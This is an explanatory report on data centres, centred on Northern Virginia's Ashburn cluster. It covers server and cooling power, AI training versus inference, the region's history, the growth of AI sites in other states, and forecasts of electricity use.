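# Data centres as the physical base of AI: Northern Virginia, electricity, water and the rules on where they are built

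## What is a data centre, and what does AI use it for?

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Websites, email, card payments and video streaming depend on data centres. Artificial intelligence (AI) does too, because companies train AI models in them and run the finished models there to answer users. Northern Virginia, in the counties outside Washington, D.C., has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) for the state's governor and legislature, put the region's share at 13 per cent of all reported capacity worldwide. About half of Virginia's data centre industry is in Loudoun County, which had paused new applications by early December 2026. The disputes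 there concern power lines, electricity bills, water, noise and tax revenue, and most of them stem from how much electricity the machines use.

### Inside the building

A modern data centre looks like a warehouse from the outside. The smallest cover a few thousand square feet and the largest more than a million. Inside, the equipment sits in long rows of racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall.

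Servers are the computers that process data. Every server has a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip found in any computer. Servers for AI usually also have accelerators, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. Storage systems hold files and backups, and network equipment moves data between machines and out to the internet. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for around 60 per cent of the electricity used in a modern data centre, storage for about 5 per cent and network equipment for up to 5 per cent. Cooling takes from 7 per cent in the most efficient large facilities to over 30 per cent in poorly optimised company-owned ones.

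Electricity arrives from a high-voltage line at a substation next to the building, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes to the racks through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over instantly if the grid fails and supplies power until the diesel generators start. The generators rarely have to run because of an outage. Most operators told JLARC that each of their sites had had at most two minor outages in two years.

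Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts (kW), and fans and air conditioning can remove the resulting heat. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, contrasts this with a rack of 72 AI chips, which draws over 100 kW in a cabinet that takes up half a square metre of floor. Air cannot carry that much heat out of such a small space fast enough, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop. Equipment outdoors then releases the heat, either by evaporating water or by blowing air over refrigerator coils, and the choice of method strongly affects how much water a site consumes. Epoch AI's analysts use these outdoor cooling units, along with rows of generators and substations, to identify AI data centres in satellite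 images.

### A stored file and a chatbot prompt

When someone opens a photograph stored online, the request travels by fibre-optic cable to a data centre, where a router directs it into the building's network. A load balancer, a device that spreads incoming work among servers, passes the request to a server with spare capacity. That server checks that the user may see the photograph, finds where it is stored and requests it through the switches that connect the machines. The storage system reads the file from a drive, and the server sends a copy back along the same route.

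Very little of this is calculation, because the photograph already exists and only has to be found and copied. A data centre for cloud computing (computing that customers rent over the internet) runs tens or hundreds of millions of such jobs, each drawing very little power. *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power swings, explains that control software staggers the jobs' starts, so the building's total power changes slowly, over minutes or hours.

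A chatbot prompt enters the building by the same route, but accelerators have to compute the answer rather than retrieve it from a drive. Routing software first assigns the prompt to one of many running copies of the model, based on periodic snapshots of how busy each copy is. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that these snapshots can be out of date by the time the software uses them.

The server then processes text in two phases, as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in a block of memory called the key-value cache. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it runs the model again, reads the entire cache and adds an entry to it. The chip's calculation speed limits prefill, while the speed of reading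 data from memory limits decode.

During decode, the server reads the whole cache once for every token of the answer, and the cache grows with each token. For a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, the final cache holds *S + T* positions, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the final cache holds 1,500 positions, but the server has read about 625,000, counting repeats. AI chips have so much very fast memory because of this repeated reading.

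One server processes requests from many users together in a batch. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves the batch after any step and a waiting request takes its place at the next step. A larger batch uses the hardware more fully but makes every step slower, so operators balance cost against reply speed.

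A chatbot's servers can be a long way from its users because sending data takes far less time than generating an answer. Epoch AI calculates that, for a model running in Texas and a user in New York, data takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel through 2,500 km of fibre, while a 1,000-word answer takes around 10 seconds to generate. This travel time, called latency, matters more for financial transactions, and perhaps for AI systems that steer vehicles or run video games.

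### Training and inference

Inference is the computation that produces a trained model's answers to prompts. Training comes first and sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, accelerators process a batch of data and calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. They combine these corrections, each updates its own copy of the model, and they move on to the next batch.

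Because the pooling happens after every batch, a slow connection anywhere holds up the whole run. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that this is why the machines are put in one building. High-speed links join chips within a server and servers within a site. Data takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to travel between distant sites, and *PowerScale* (2026) adds that the capacity of those connections is limited and variable. Distance from users hardly matters to a training run, since nobody is waiting for a reply. JLARC therefore expected that training could draw data centres to places far from the established markets.

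Large training runs keep tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs in step, so the chips stop calculating at the same time to exchange results. When they do, the electricity load of a large cluster can fall by 80 to 95 per cent within a fraction of a second, which does not happen in ordinary cloud computing. *EasyRider* reports that these falls occur every few seconds.

Developers can split a training run between data centres, and some have. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, though the distances between the sites are not public. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model for several rounds before the sites exchange updates. Simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* found that this adds very little to the total computation unless there are many sites and they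 are short of memory and bandwidth, but nobody has published the overhead for the largest models. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training is outgrowing individual data centres, but Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for two years because the biggest sites were growing fast enough to hold it.

Training and inference also use hardware differently. A training run occupies its chips day and night for weeks or months. Inference comes in bursts of seconds and follows the habits of users, so a company must install enough servers for its busiest hour and leave many of them underused for the rest of the day. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, models national electricity use and assumes that training servers run at 80 per cent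 of their computing capability on average and inference servers at only 20 per cent by 2030. These figures come from conversations with industry experts, and there are almost no measurements to check them against. The same model attributes about 35 per cent of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 to training, falling to roughly 20 per cent in 2030, so on its assumptions inference already uses most of AI's electricity. Inference also has less demanding hardware requirements, since smaller models can run on servers without accelerators.

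### Who owns data centres, and how many serve AI

JLARC sorts the industry into three types:

- **Enterprise** data centres belong to a single company, typically a bank or an insurer, and serve that company's own needs. Many occupy part of an office building or corporate campus.
- **Colocation** data centres rent out space, power and cooling. The tenants, often 20 or more, bring their own computers and staff.
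- **Hyperscale** data centres are very large facilities built for one of the major technology companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The company may own the building or lease it.

Computing work has moved steadily from enterprise data centres to colocation and hyperscale facilities. These facilities made up less than a tenth of deployments in 2010 and held 74 per cent of all servers by 2023, according to Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*.

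A second distinction, between a building and a campus, matters whenever someone quotes a size. Virginia had about 340 data centre buildings on roughly 150 sites when JLARC counted them in 2024. A large building may need 100 megawatts (MW) or more, while a campus under one owner can need several hundred, and sometimes more than one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for the AI company OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 147 MW for each building, and the developer plans 1.2 GW for the whole campus.

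Most existing data centres predate the AI boom and do ordinary cloud work. Of the 30.9 million servers operating in the United States in 2024, Smith and colleagues count 4.2 million with accelerators, fewer than one in seven. Servers with accelerators each use far more electricity than the others, so AI's share of the power is larger than its share of the servers. The pattern is similar in Virginia, where JLARC counts about 150 data centres of every kind and Epoch AI finds seven of the 96 large AI data centres it tracks worldwide. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and estimates that it covers a little under half of the world's AI computing. Older buildings may also hold some AI servers. Even so, a rule on data centres in Virginia applies mostly to buildings that store files, run websites and process payments.

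### Power, energy and overhead

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and 876,000 MWh, or 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. Power determines the size of the lines, transformers and power plants that a site needs, while energy determines the fuel burned and most of the bill. Data centres use on average around half of the grid capacity they request, according to Smith and colleagues, who warn that the figure is poorly documented. At that rate, a 100 MW connection would deliver about 0.44 TWh a year.

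For scale, JLARC notes that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. Comparisons with households are less consistent. JLARC's figures imply about 2.5 kW per household and the IEA's about 1 kW, probably because JLARC's reflect demand at busy times and the IEA's an average over the year. A news story using the IEA's figures can therefore equate the same data centre with two and a half times as many homes as one using JLARC's.

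Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If the equipment uses 100 MWh and the whole site uses 120 MWh, the PUE is 1.2, and the extra 20 MWh goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Mytton reports that the average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023. For the United States in 2024, Smith and colleagues estimate 1.45 overall but 1.145 for facilities that serve AI, which use more efficient liquid cooling. Overhead rises on hot days, so a developer must plan the grid connection around a higher figure than the annual average. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak for the largest technology companies, although Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025.

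PUE measures only overhead. An idle server still counts as computing equipment, so a site full of underused machines can have an excellent PUE.

### From one accelerator to a campus

An accelerator never draws power alone, because it needs a share of its server's CPUs, memory and network links. For the H100, the NVIDIA chip that together with its close successor dominated shipments in 2024, a reasonable figure with the server included is 1.4 kW. A cluster of 100,000 then needs

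100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

for its computers. At a PUE of 1.2 the site as a whole needs 140 × 1.2 = 168 MW, as much as 17 of JLARC's towns.

Newer chips draw more than twice as much. NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the rating of the chip alone as 2.3 kW, raised from 1.8 kW shortly before launch. Supermicro, in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and NVIDIA, in its specification for a 100 MW site, have both published figures for the whole system, but these give quite different power totals for 100,000 GPUs.

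| Published figure | Power per GPU | Site with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro: cooling for 227 kW per rack of 72 | 3.15 kW (rack only) | 378 MW at a PUE of 1.2 |
| Supermicro: 5 MW for each block of 1,152 | 4.34 kW | 434 MW |
| NVIDIA: 40,000 in a 100 MW site | 2.5 kW (whole site) | 250 MW |

The first two rows differ because a cluster also needs switches and management computers outside the GPU racks. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for them, which raises 378 MW to 431 MW. NVIDIA's lower figure is possible only if the racks draw well below the 227 kW that Supermicro's cooling allows for. Operators do limit their chips' power in this way. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that engineers at one large working cluster capped each previous-generation GPU at 1,020 watts to keep the racks close to their power budget. A count of chips therefore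 gives only a wide range for a site's demand. Even the bottom of that range equals the demand of a city of 250,000 people.

### Who does what in American electricity

A load of that size involves four bodies. The utility connects the data centre, delivers the power and sends the bill. In much of Virginia the utility is Dominion Energy, and elsewhere it may be a cooperative owned by its customers. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market for Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states, and requires utilities to secure enough generating capacity plus a reserve. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, and therefore PJM's rules. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) regulates Virginia's utilities, sets the rates that homes and businesses pay, and approves new transmission lines. PJM and the utilities plan transmission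 together, but no one plans power plants for the whole region, and JLARC concludes that nothing guarantees that companies will build all the plants PJM's territory needs. In Virginia, local governments, rather than any of these four bodies, decide whether a data centre may be built on a given piece of land.

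## Why did so many data centres gather in Northern Virginia?

Early internet companies linked their networks in Northern Virginia in the 1990s, close to open land and cheap, reliable power. Every data centre that followed made the area more useful to the next one. Each of these advantages also existed in other regions that grew far less, so no single one explains the cluster. AI has weakened the area's appeal, and the largest AI sites of 2026 are in other states, but almost no space in Northern Virginia's rented data centres is vacant.

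### How big the cluster is

In 2024 JLARC counted about 340 data centre buildings across Virginia, with 63 million square feet of floor space on 7,200 acres, slightly less than the area of the state's largest park. JLARC put their demand at about 5,050 MW, as much as 2 million Virginia households use. Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties have 80 per cent of the state's industry. The densest part is Data Center Alley, around Ashburn in eastern Loudoun, just north of Dulles International Airport. Northern Virginia's capacity was more than twice that of Beijing, the second-largest market in the world, and nearly three times that of the area around Hillsboro, Oregon, the second-largest in the United States.

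Newer totals are much larger, partly because they measure capacity, the amount of power the buildings could draw. JLARC's figure came from the utilities' forecast of what the buildings would draw at the year's peak. Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* (2026), a summary of the property firm's annual comparison, gives Virginia 11.3 GW of operating capacity, still the most of any market. Growth accounts for much of the difference but probably not all of it. By the firm's 2024 figures, which JLARC cites, Virginia would have had only 9 or 10 GW even if developers had finished every project then in the pipeline, so the firm probably counts more buildings now.

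*North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), from CBRE, another property firm, lists only 4,496.5 MW in Northern Virginia in mid-2026. It appears to count only colocation space, because the 10.8 MW it lists as free is 0.24 per cent of the total, the same vacancy rate that CBRE's *Colocation Insights* reports for colocation. If so, it omits the buildings that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own and run themselves. *Virginia Data Center Market*, from the trade directory Baxtel, lists 138 operating sites and about 4,645 MW in the state for Amazon alone.

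*Data Centers in Loudoun*, a guide by the campaign group Piedmont Environmental Council, says data centre demand in Loudoun grew from 1 GW in 2018 to 5.33 GW in 2025. JLARC's figures imply only about 2.5 GW in 2024, so the 5.33 GW may be installed or contracted capacity rather than peak demand.

Counts of buildings vary just as widely. Virginia Business cites 254 operating data centres statewide from CoStar, a property data firm that mostly leaves out small telecom sites. *POWERLESS Loudoun County as a Case Study for Data Centers* (2026), a student thesis, puts the number in Loudoun alone at 200. According to Utility Dive, Dominion's chief executive, Robert Blue, said the utility had connected 450. Baxtel's *Northern Virginia Data Center Market* lists 605 facilities, including some not yet built.

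CBRE's figures are the best for comparing the region with its American rivals because they use the same definition for every market. Northern Virginia has 41 per cent of the capacity in the eight main North American markets, slightly more than Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth and Phoenix combined. Its lead seems to have narrowed. Mullin (2023) reported in *Virginia's Data Centers and Economic Development*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that Northern Virginia was bigger than the next five American markets combined. Cushman & Wakefield now ranks Virginia third in the world, behind Dallas and Atlanta, on a score that combines size with the supply of land and power, regulation and other factors.

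### How the cluster began

In the mid-twentieth century, companies that processed data for federal agencies settled in the Washington suburbs to be near their customers, and government laboratories settled there too. The internet grew out of Defense Department projects, and by the early 1990s several of the companies selling access to it were based in the area. They decided to connect their networks to one another there, and TaoSecurity's *A Brief History of the Internet in Northern Virginia* (2015) treats this decision as the main reason for the data centres that followed.

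Network companies connected to each other at an internet exchange point, where networks plug into shared switches and hand traffic to each other directly. Without one nearby, data passing between two neighbouring companies may travel hundreds of miles to a distant hub and back. Metropolitan Area Exchange, East (MAE-East) opened in 1992 at Tysons Corner in Fairfax County. About half of the internet traffic of the early 1990s reputedly passed through the building, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *8100 Boone Blvd. Data Center, Virginia*. In 1993 the National Science Foundation, which was handing the internet's main network over to private companies, made MAE-East one of four official Network Access Points. John (2016), in *Ingrid Burrington on North Virginia*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, points out that MAE-East was already running by then and that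 the foundation had modelled its scheme on it. So although federal money helped to create the network companies, they chose the location of the exchange themselves.

By 1998 MAE-East had moved to Loudoun County, where America Online, then a leading internet provider, had its headquarters. *Dateline Ashburn* (Neenan and Casper, 2025) describes how Equinix, founded that year, took over the role of the congested exchange. Equinix built large facilities in Ashburn that combined rented space for computers with switches for exchanging traffic. No network operator owned the buildings, so competitors could meet there on equal terms, and many moved their connections from MAE-East. Telecommunications companies laid fibre to the buildings along railway and utility routes. The extra fibre shortened delays and attracted more companies, whose business paid for more fibre.

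Data centres also need large, flat sites, and Loudoun had them beside the airport. Fletcher Mangum, a consultant whose firm has studied the industry for a Northern Virginia business group, told Mullin that electricity was relatively cheap and that the power companies could connect new customers quickly. As the internet grew, operators had another reason to build nearby, because federal agencies, their contractors and technology firms in the region had enormous amounts of data to store. Permissive zoning and a state sales tax exemption also helped, but the exemption applies throughout Virginia, so it cannot explain why three counties have most of the industry.

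People in the industry often say that 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic passes through Data Center Alley. Mullin calls the claim difficult to verify. Data Center Knowledge reported that Jim Leach, a marketing executive at a data centre company in the region, told a conference it "can't be proven".

### Why each building attracts another

Inside an exchange building, a tenant can run a cable straight to another tenant's equipment. Equinix's exchange in Ashburn connects more than 350 networks. Among 350 networks there are

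350 × 349 ÷ 2 = 61,075

possible pairs, and the next network to arrive can reach all 350 from a single rented space. If it chose a new building in another state, it would have to lease a line back to Ashburn or pay another network to carry its traffic. Each tenant thus makes the building more valuable to the others, and a rival site with ten networks has little to offer them even at a lower rent. Ashburn now has 17 buildings with exchange switches, run by four operators, according to a count that Neenan and Casper cite.

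Cloud companies have a separate reason to build near their existing sites. They sell computing by region, and a region is usually several groups of data centres some miles apart, so that a fire or power failure at one does not stop the rest. When a customer changes an important record, such as a bank balance, the software writes the change at two or more of these sites and waits for each to confirm it, which takes longer the farther apart they are. Neenan and Casper put the delay on fibre at roughly 1 millisecond for every 50 miles, which is about right for a signal's round trip.

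| Distance between sites | Wait for one confirmed write | 100 writes, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 1,000 miles | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds |

Amazon opened its first cloud region in Northern Virginia in 2006. A company adding capacity to a region there has to build within a few dozen miles of its existing data centres. Customers who keep their data in the region have reason to run their programs there too, to limit delay, and their spending pays for more buildings. Card payments are especially sensitive to delay, and Visa has a data centre in Loudoun that processes many thousands of transactions a second.

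Data centres also attract workers and suppliers. Building one takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak. Where many projects are under way, electricians and pipefitters can go from one to the next without leaving the area. A Northern Virginia electrical workers' union told JLARC that its apprentice intake had risen from 300 to 500 per course in a few years. Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment, opened a factory in Rockbridge County, in the west of the state, and its general manager says customers in Data Center Alley value having it close by. Developers elsewhere must bring in crews and parts from further away, which increases the risk of delay.

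Specialised developers such as Digital Realty emerged alongside the operators. They build large facilities and lease them to technology companies, and in Northern Virginia they can count on both tenants and buyers. Digital Realty recently agreed to pay $3.5 billion for a stake in three fully leased data centres there.

Growth has also made it harder to build in Loudoun. Land has become scarce and expensive, and Dominion takes four to seven years to connect a typical project to the grid. Joining the cluster helps newcomers only as long as the savings from good network connections and nearby suppliers outweigh the price of land and the wait for power. That is less likely for a company that needs few network connections and a great deal of power.

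### Regions with the same advantages

An exchange point alone does not explain the size of Ashburn's cluster, since several other places had one and now have far less data centre capacity. The National Science Foundation's other access points were in Chicago, San Francisco and Pennsauken, New Jersey, according to a history of the industry by VEDP, Virginia's economic development agency. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, had MAE-East's western counterpart, in a building that is still among the best connected in the country, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *55 South Market Street Data Center, California*. On CBRE's figures, Chicago has a fifth of Northern Virginia's colocation capacity, Silicon Valley has about a ninth, and the New York area, the closest of the eight markets to Pennsauken, has 4 per cent.

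Silicon Valley had fibre, skilled workers and many of the industry's biggest customers, but it lacked room and power. Its data centre supply grew by 4 per cent in 2025, which CBRE (2026) attributes to power constraints and high construction costs. Northern Virginia's grew by 37 per cent that year, according to CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026). Local constraints have also pushed Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore down the world rankings in two years, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*. Amsterdam fell even though it has one of the world's busiest internet exchanges.

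Maryland's suburbs also border Washington and have large federal laboratories, but none of CBRE's eight main data centre markets is in Maryland, so being close to the federal government is not what sets Northern Virginia apart.

Land and electricity seem to be enough to attract data centres that technology companies build for their own use, but colocation depends much more on an established exchange. TechInsights ranks Oregon, Iowa and Ohio directly behind Northern Virginia and Beijing in hyperscale capacity, and all three have plenty of open land. However, none of CBRE's eight colocation markets is in Iowa or Ohio. A technology company can fill a building in Iowa with its own servers and connect it to its own network, whereas a colocation owner has to attract dozens of tenants who want to reach one another.

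Parts of south-west Virginia lack both flat land and access to power, and many of the state's poorer rural areas are far from customers. Northern Virginia's history also suggests that land mattered. MAE-East began in Fairfax, but Loudoun, which had more room, ended up with about half of the state's data centre industry.

These comparisons are crude, because the regions differ in many ways at once and there is no way to know how Northern Virginia would have developed without MAE-East. They are consistent with the idea that the exchange determined where the first data centres went, while land and power determined how long the cluster could keep growing. Few other places had a major exchange with so much buildable land around it.

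### Where the largest AI sites are

Because training can be done at a distance, a developer gains almost nothing by paying Ashburn's prices for it. The biggest AI sites now operating support this. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their IT power, which is the power the computing equipment needs, excluding cooling. The last row adds up the estimates for three neighbouring sites in Virginia, from Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* (2026), *QTS Richmond 2* (2026) and *QTS Richmond 3* (2026).

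| AI site | State | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW |
| QTS Richmond 1, 2 and 3 combined | Virginia | 562 MW |

Together, the three Virginia sites have less than half the power of Colossus 2. They are outside Richmond, more than 100 miles by road from Ashburn. The power figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 per cent of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The last three rows could easily be in the wrong order, but an error of that size in either figure would not close the gap between Colossus 2 and the Virginia sites.

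Epoch AI expects the five largest AI data centres in 2028 to be outside Virginia, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, with between 1,531 and 2,263 MW each. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which makes it increasingly hard to fit the largest sites into a crowded county. A developer told Virginia Business that "you can't find 500 acres of developable land in Loudoun County". China shows a similar pattern. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes one of the country's largest AI sites, which is in Inner Mongolia rather than Beijing, China's biggest data centre market.

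Waiting for power explains less than it first seems to. The average wait for a large new connection across the Americas is about five years, according to Cushman & Wakefield, which is within Dominion's range of four to seven. Developers can shorten the wait by building their own power plants, which is easier on a large rural site.

Virginia is still a major location for AI. It has seven large sites on Epoch AI's list, the same number as Ohio, and only Texas has more, with 15. But Texas is growing much faster. Its hyperscale capacity rose by 71 per cent in a year, against 36 per cent worldwide, by TechInsights' count. The property firm JLL forecasts that, at the current pace, Texas will pass Virginia as the world's largest market by 2030 (Building Design+Construction, *Unprecedented data center growth extends beyond traditional markets*, 2026). Even then, Texas would not have a single cluster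 like Ashburn's, because its sites are spread over several regions hundreds of miles apart.

### South along Interstate 95

Inside Virginia, data centre construction is spreading south along Interstate 95, the highway from Washington to Richmond. JLARC reported in 2024 that seven localities had recently approved their first data centre campuses or were considering applications for them. By then, Amazon had agreed with the state to invest $35 billion in new Virginia locations by 2040, much of it along this route. By January 2026, Loudoun was at risk of losing its lead in hyperscale development to counties further south, according to CoStar's *Hyperscale developers push into new territory in world’s largest data center market* (2026).

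In Stafford County, the developer Stack has finished the frame of the first of 19 buildings on a campus that will need 1 GW. In Caroline County, CleanArc has begun an $11 billion campus, SWVA Today reports. Amazon has been acquiring land in Spotsylvania and Louisa counties for later use, according to DC Byte, a market research firm. Virginia's largest operating campus, QTS's in Henrico County next to Richmond, is already at this end of the corridor. The campus has 921 MW of capacity, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects.

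Cheaper land and more welcoming county governments explain much of this movement, but the corridor also has its own network connections. Two undersea cables, one to Europe and one to South America, come ashore at Virginia Beach, and Henrico is roughly halfway between there and Ashburn. At Neenan and Casper's rate, a site near Richmond is only two or three milliseconds from Ashburn, so an operator there keeps most of the benefit of being near the exchanges, which it would lose in West Texas.

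### What stays near Ashburn

Demand for data centre space around Ashburn remains strong. In the first half of 2026, tenants in Northern Virginia took up 468 MW more colocation space than they gave up, the highest figure of CBRE's eight markets. They have already reserved all the space due to open in 2026, and Amazon has bought another 122 acres in Loudoun. But builders have shifted some of their work elsewhere. In mid-2026, Atlanta had nearly 2,900 MW under construction, more than Northern Virginia for the first time.

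Cleanview does not label campuses as AI or cloud, because most new ones can serve both, so it is unclear how much of the demand is for AI. Chatbots also tolerate distance, so they alone would give operators little reason to choose Ashburn. The large sites in Tennessee and Texas can run inference as well as training. An AI agent that looks up a company's records 100 times during a task would lose about two seconds if the records were 1,000 miles away, which hardly matters when each step takes the model several seconds. Distance matters more for a fraud check on a card payment, because the shopper is waiting and the whole calculation may have to finish in a fraction of a second.

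Most other inference is tied to Northern Virginia mainly by its data. Companies that have kept their records in a cloud region there for years can most easily run a model in the same region. Sending the records elsewhere means copying and securing them again, and banks and health care companies often require that sensitive information never leave the region. Ordinary cloud work is even harder to move, because the databases, the programs that use them and the backup copies all have to stay close together. A cloud company can put its next training campus in Texas without its customers noticing, but closing a region in Loudoun would force thousands of them to move their systems.

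New data centres in other states will also need to connect to exchange points. Neenan and Casper cite a forecast by the Fiber Broadband Association, a trade group, of 573 new data centres within three years, most of which would need fibre links to at least three exchange points. Fourteen states have no exchange point, so their traffic already travels to hubs such as Ashburn, New York and Chicago.

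## How much electricity do data centres use, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 and roughly a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. These totals are estimates, because few operators publish what their buildings use. Forecasters agree that use will rise steeply, but their figures for the United States in 2030 differ by a factor of two. This matters in Virginia because utilities plan power plants around such forecasts. In October 2026 Dominion filed a long-range plan with nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026).

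### Totals for the world, the United States and Virginia

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's total use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. On these figures, total use rose by more than 800 TWh, and data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

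Data centres account for a larger share of electricity use in the United States. Smith and colleagues estimate that they used 192 TWh there in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. That increase would make up a third of all growth in American electricity demand over the period. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, gives a similar figure for 2024 but a very wide range for 2030 in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

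Virginia's data centres used about 32 TWh of the state's 128 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to *Virginia Electricity Demand Growth* (2024) by EPRINC, an energy research foundation in Washington. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues write in *Powering Intelligence*, a summary of EPRI's study, that Virginia is the only state where data centres use more than 20 per cent of the electricity. They expect that share to reach 39 to 57 per cent by 2030, while EPRI's list of questions and answers gives 41 to 59 per cent for the same study.

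| Area and method | Latest estimate | Share of all electricity | 2030 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh (2025) | 1.7% | 950 TWh | about 3% |
| United States, from chip shipments | 192 TWh (2024) | 4.7% | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| United States, from building projects | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 4–5% | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% |
| Virginia | 32 TWh (2023) | 25% | – | 39–59% |

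JLARC's figure of 5,050 MW for Virginia in 2024 is a peak, so it needs converting before anyone can compare it with these totals. If the average load is 80 per cent of the peak, a year's use is

5,050 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 35.4 million MWh, or about 35 TWh.

This total is close to the figure of about 36 TWh obtained by raising EPRINC's 32 TWh for 2023 by the 14 per cent that Smith and colleagues estimate for national growth in 2024. But the 80 per cent is an assumption. Stan Blackwell, who runs Dominion's data centre practice, gives an industry average of about 90 per cent (Blackwell 2025, in *Data Center Forecasting*), which would make the total 40 TWh. The 5,050 MW is also based on a utilities' forecast from August 2023, according to News From The States.

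Blackwell's 90 per cent compares a site's average use with its own highest use, whereas Smith and colleagues' estimate of 50 per cent compares it with the grid connection that the owner requested. A building with a 100 MW connection that peaks at 56 MW and averages 50 MW fits both figures. National figures also differ depending on whether they measure average use or capacity. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW, but Blanford and colleagues put the capacity of the centres' computing equipment at 35 to 44 GW.

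### How forecasters arrive at their figures

Smith and colleagues count chips. They take a market research firm's figures for the servers and accelerators shipped each year, assume that an AI server lasts five years, and so estimate how many are running. For each type of server they then calculate

average power = (utilisation × operating power) + ((1 − utilisation) × idle power),

where utilisation is the share of its computing capability that a server uses over the year. They add storage and network equipment and multiply the result by PUE, which they expect to average 1.36 nationally in 2030.

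Idle machines matter a great deal in this calculation. In 2030, on their assumptions, an inference server has a utilisation of 20 per cent and draws 20 per cent of its rated power when idle. If it drew its full rated power when busy, its average would be

(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36 of its rated power,

and 44 per cent of its electricity would go on waiting for work. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers might draw as much as half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to answer quickly. A hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20 per cent figure. When the team raised both idle power and utilisation to 30 per cent, the 2030 total rose from 649 to 782 TWh. The extra 133 TWh is more than the whole of Virginia used in 2023, and it comes from two quantities that hardly anyone has measured in commercial AI data centres.

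The total falls to 590 TWh if AI servers last four years and to 578 TWh if companies install 15 per cent fewer accelerators. The range runs from 521 TWh, if all the low values occur together, to 843 TWh, if all the high ones do. Smith and colleagues consider both cases unlikely.

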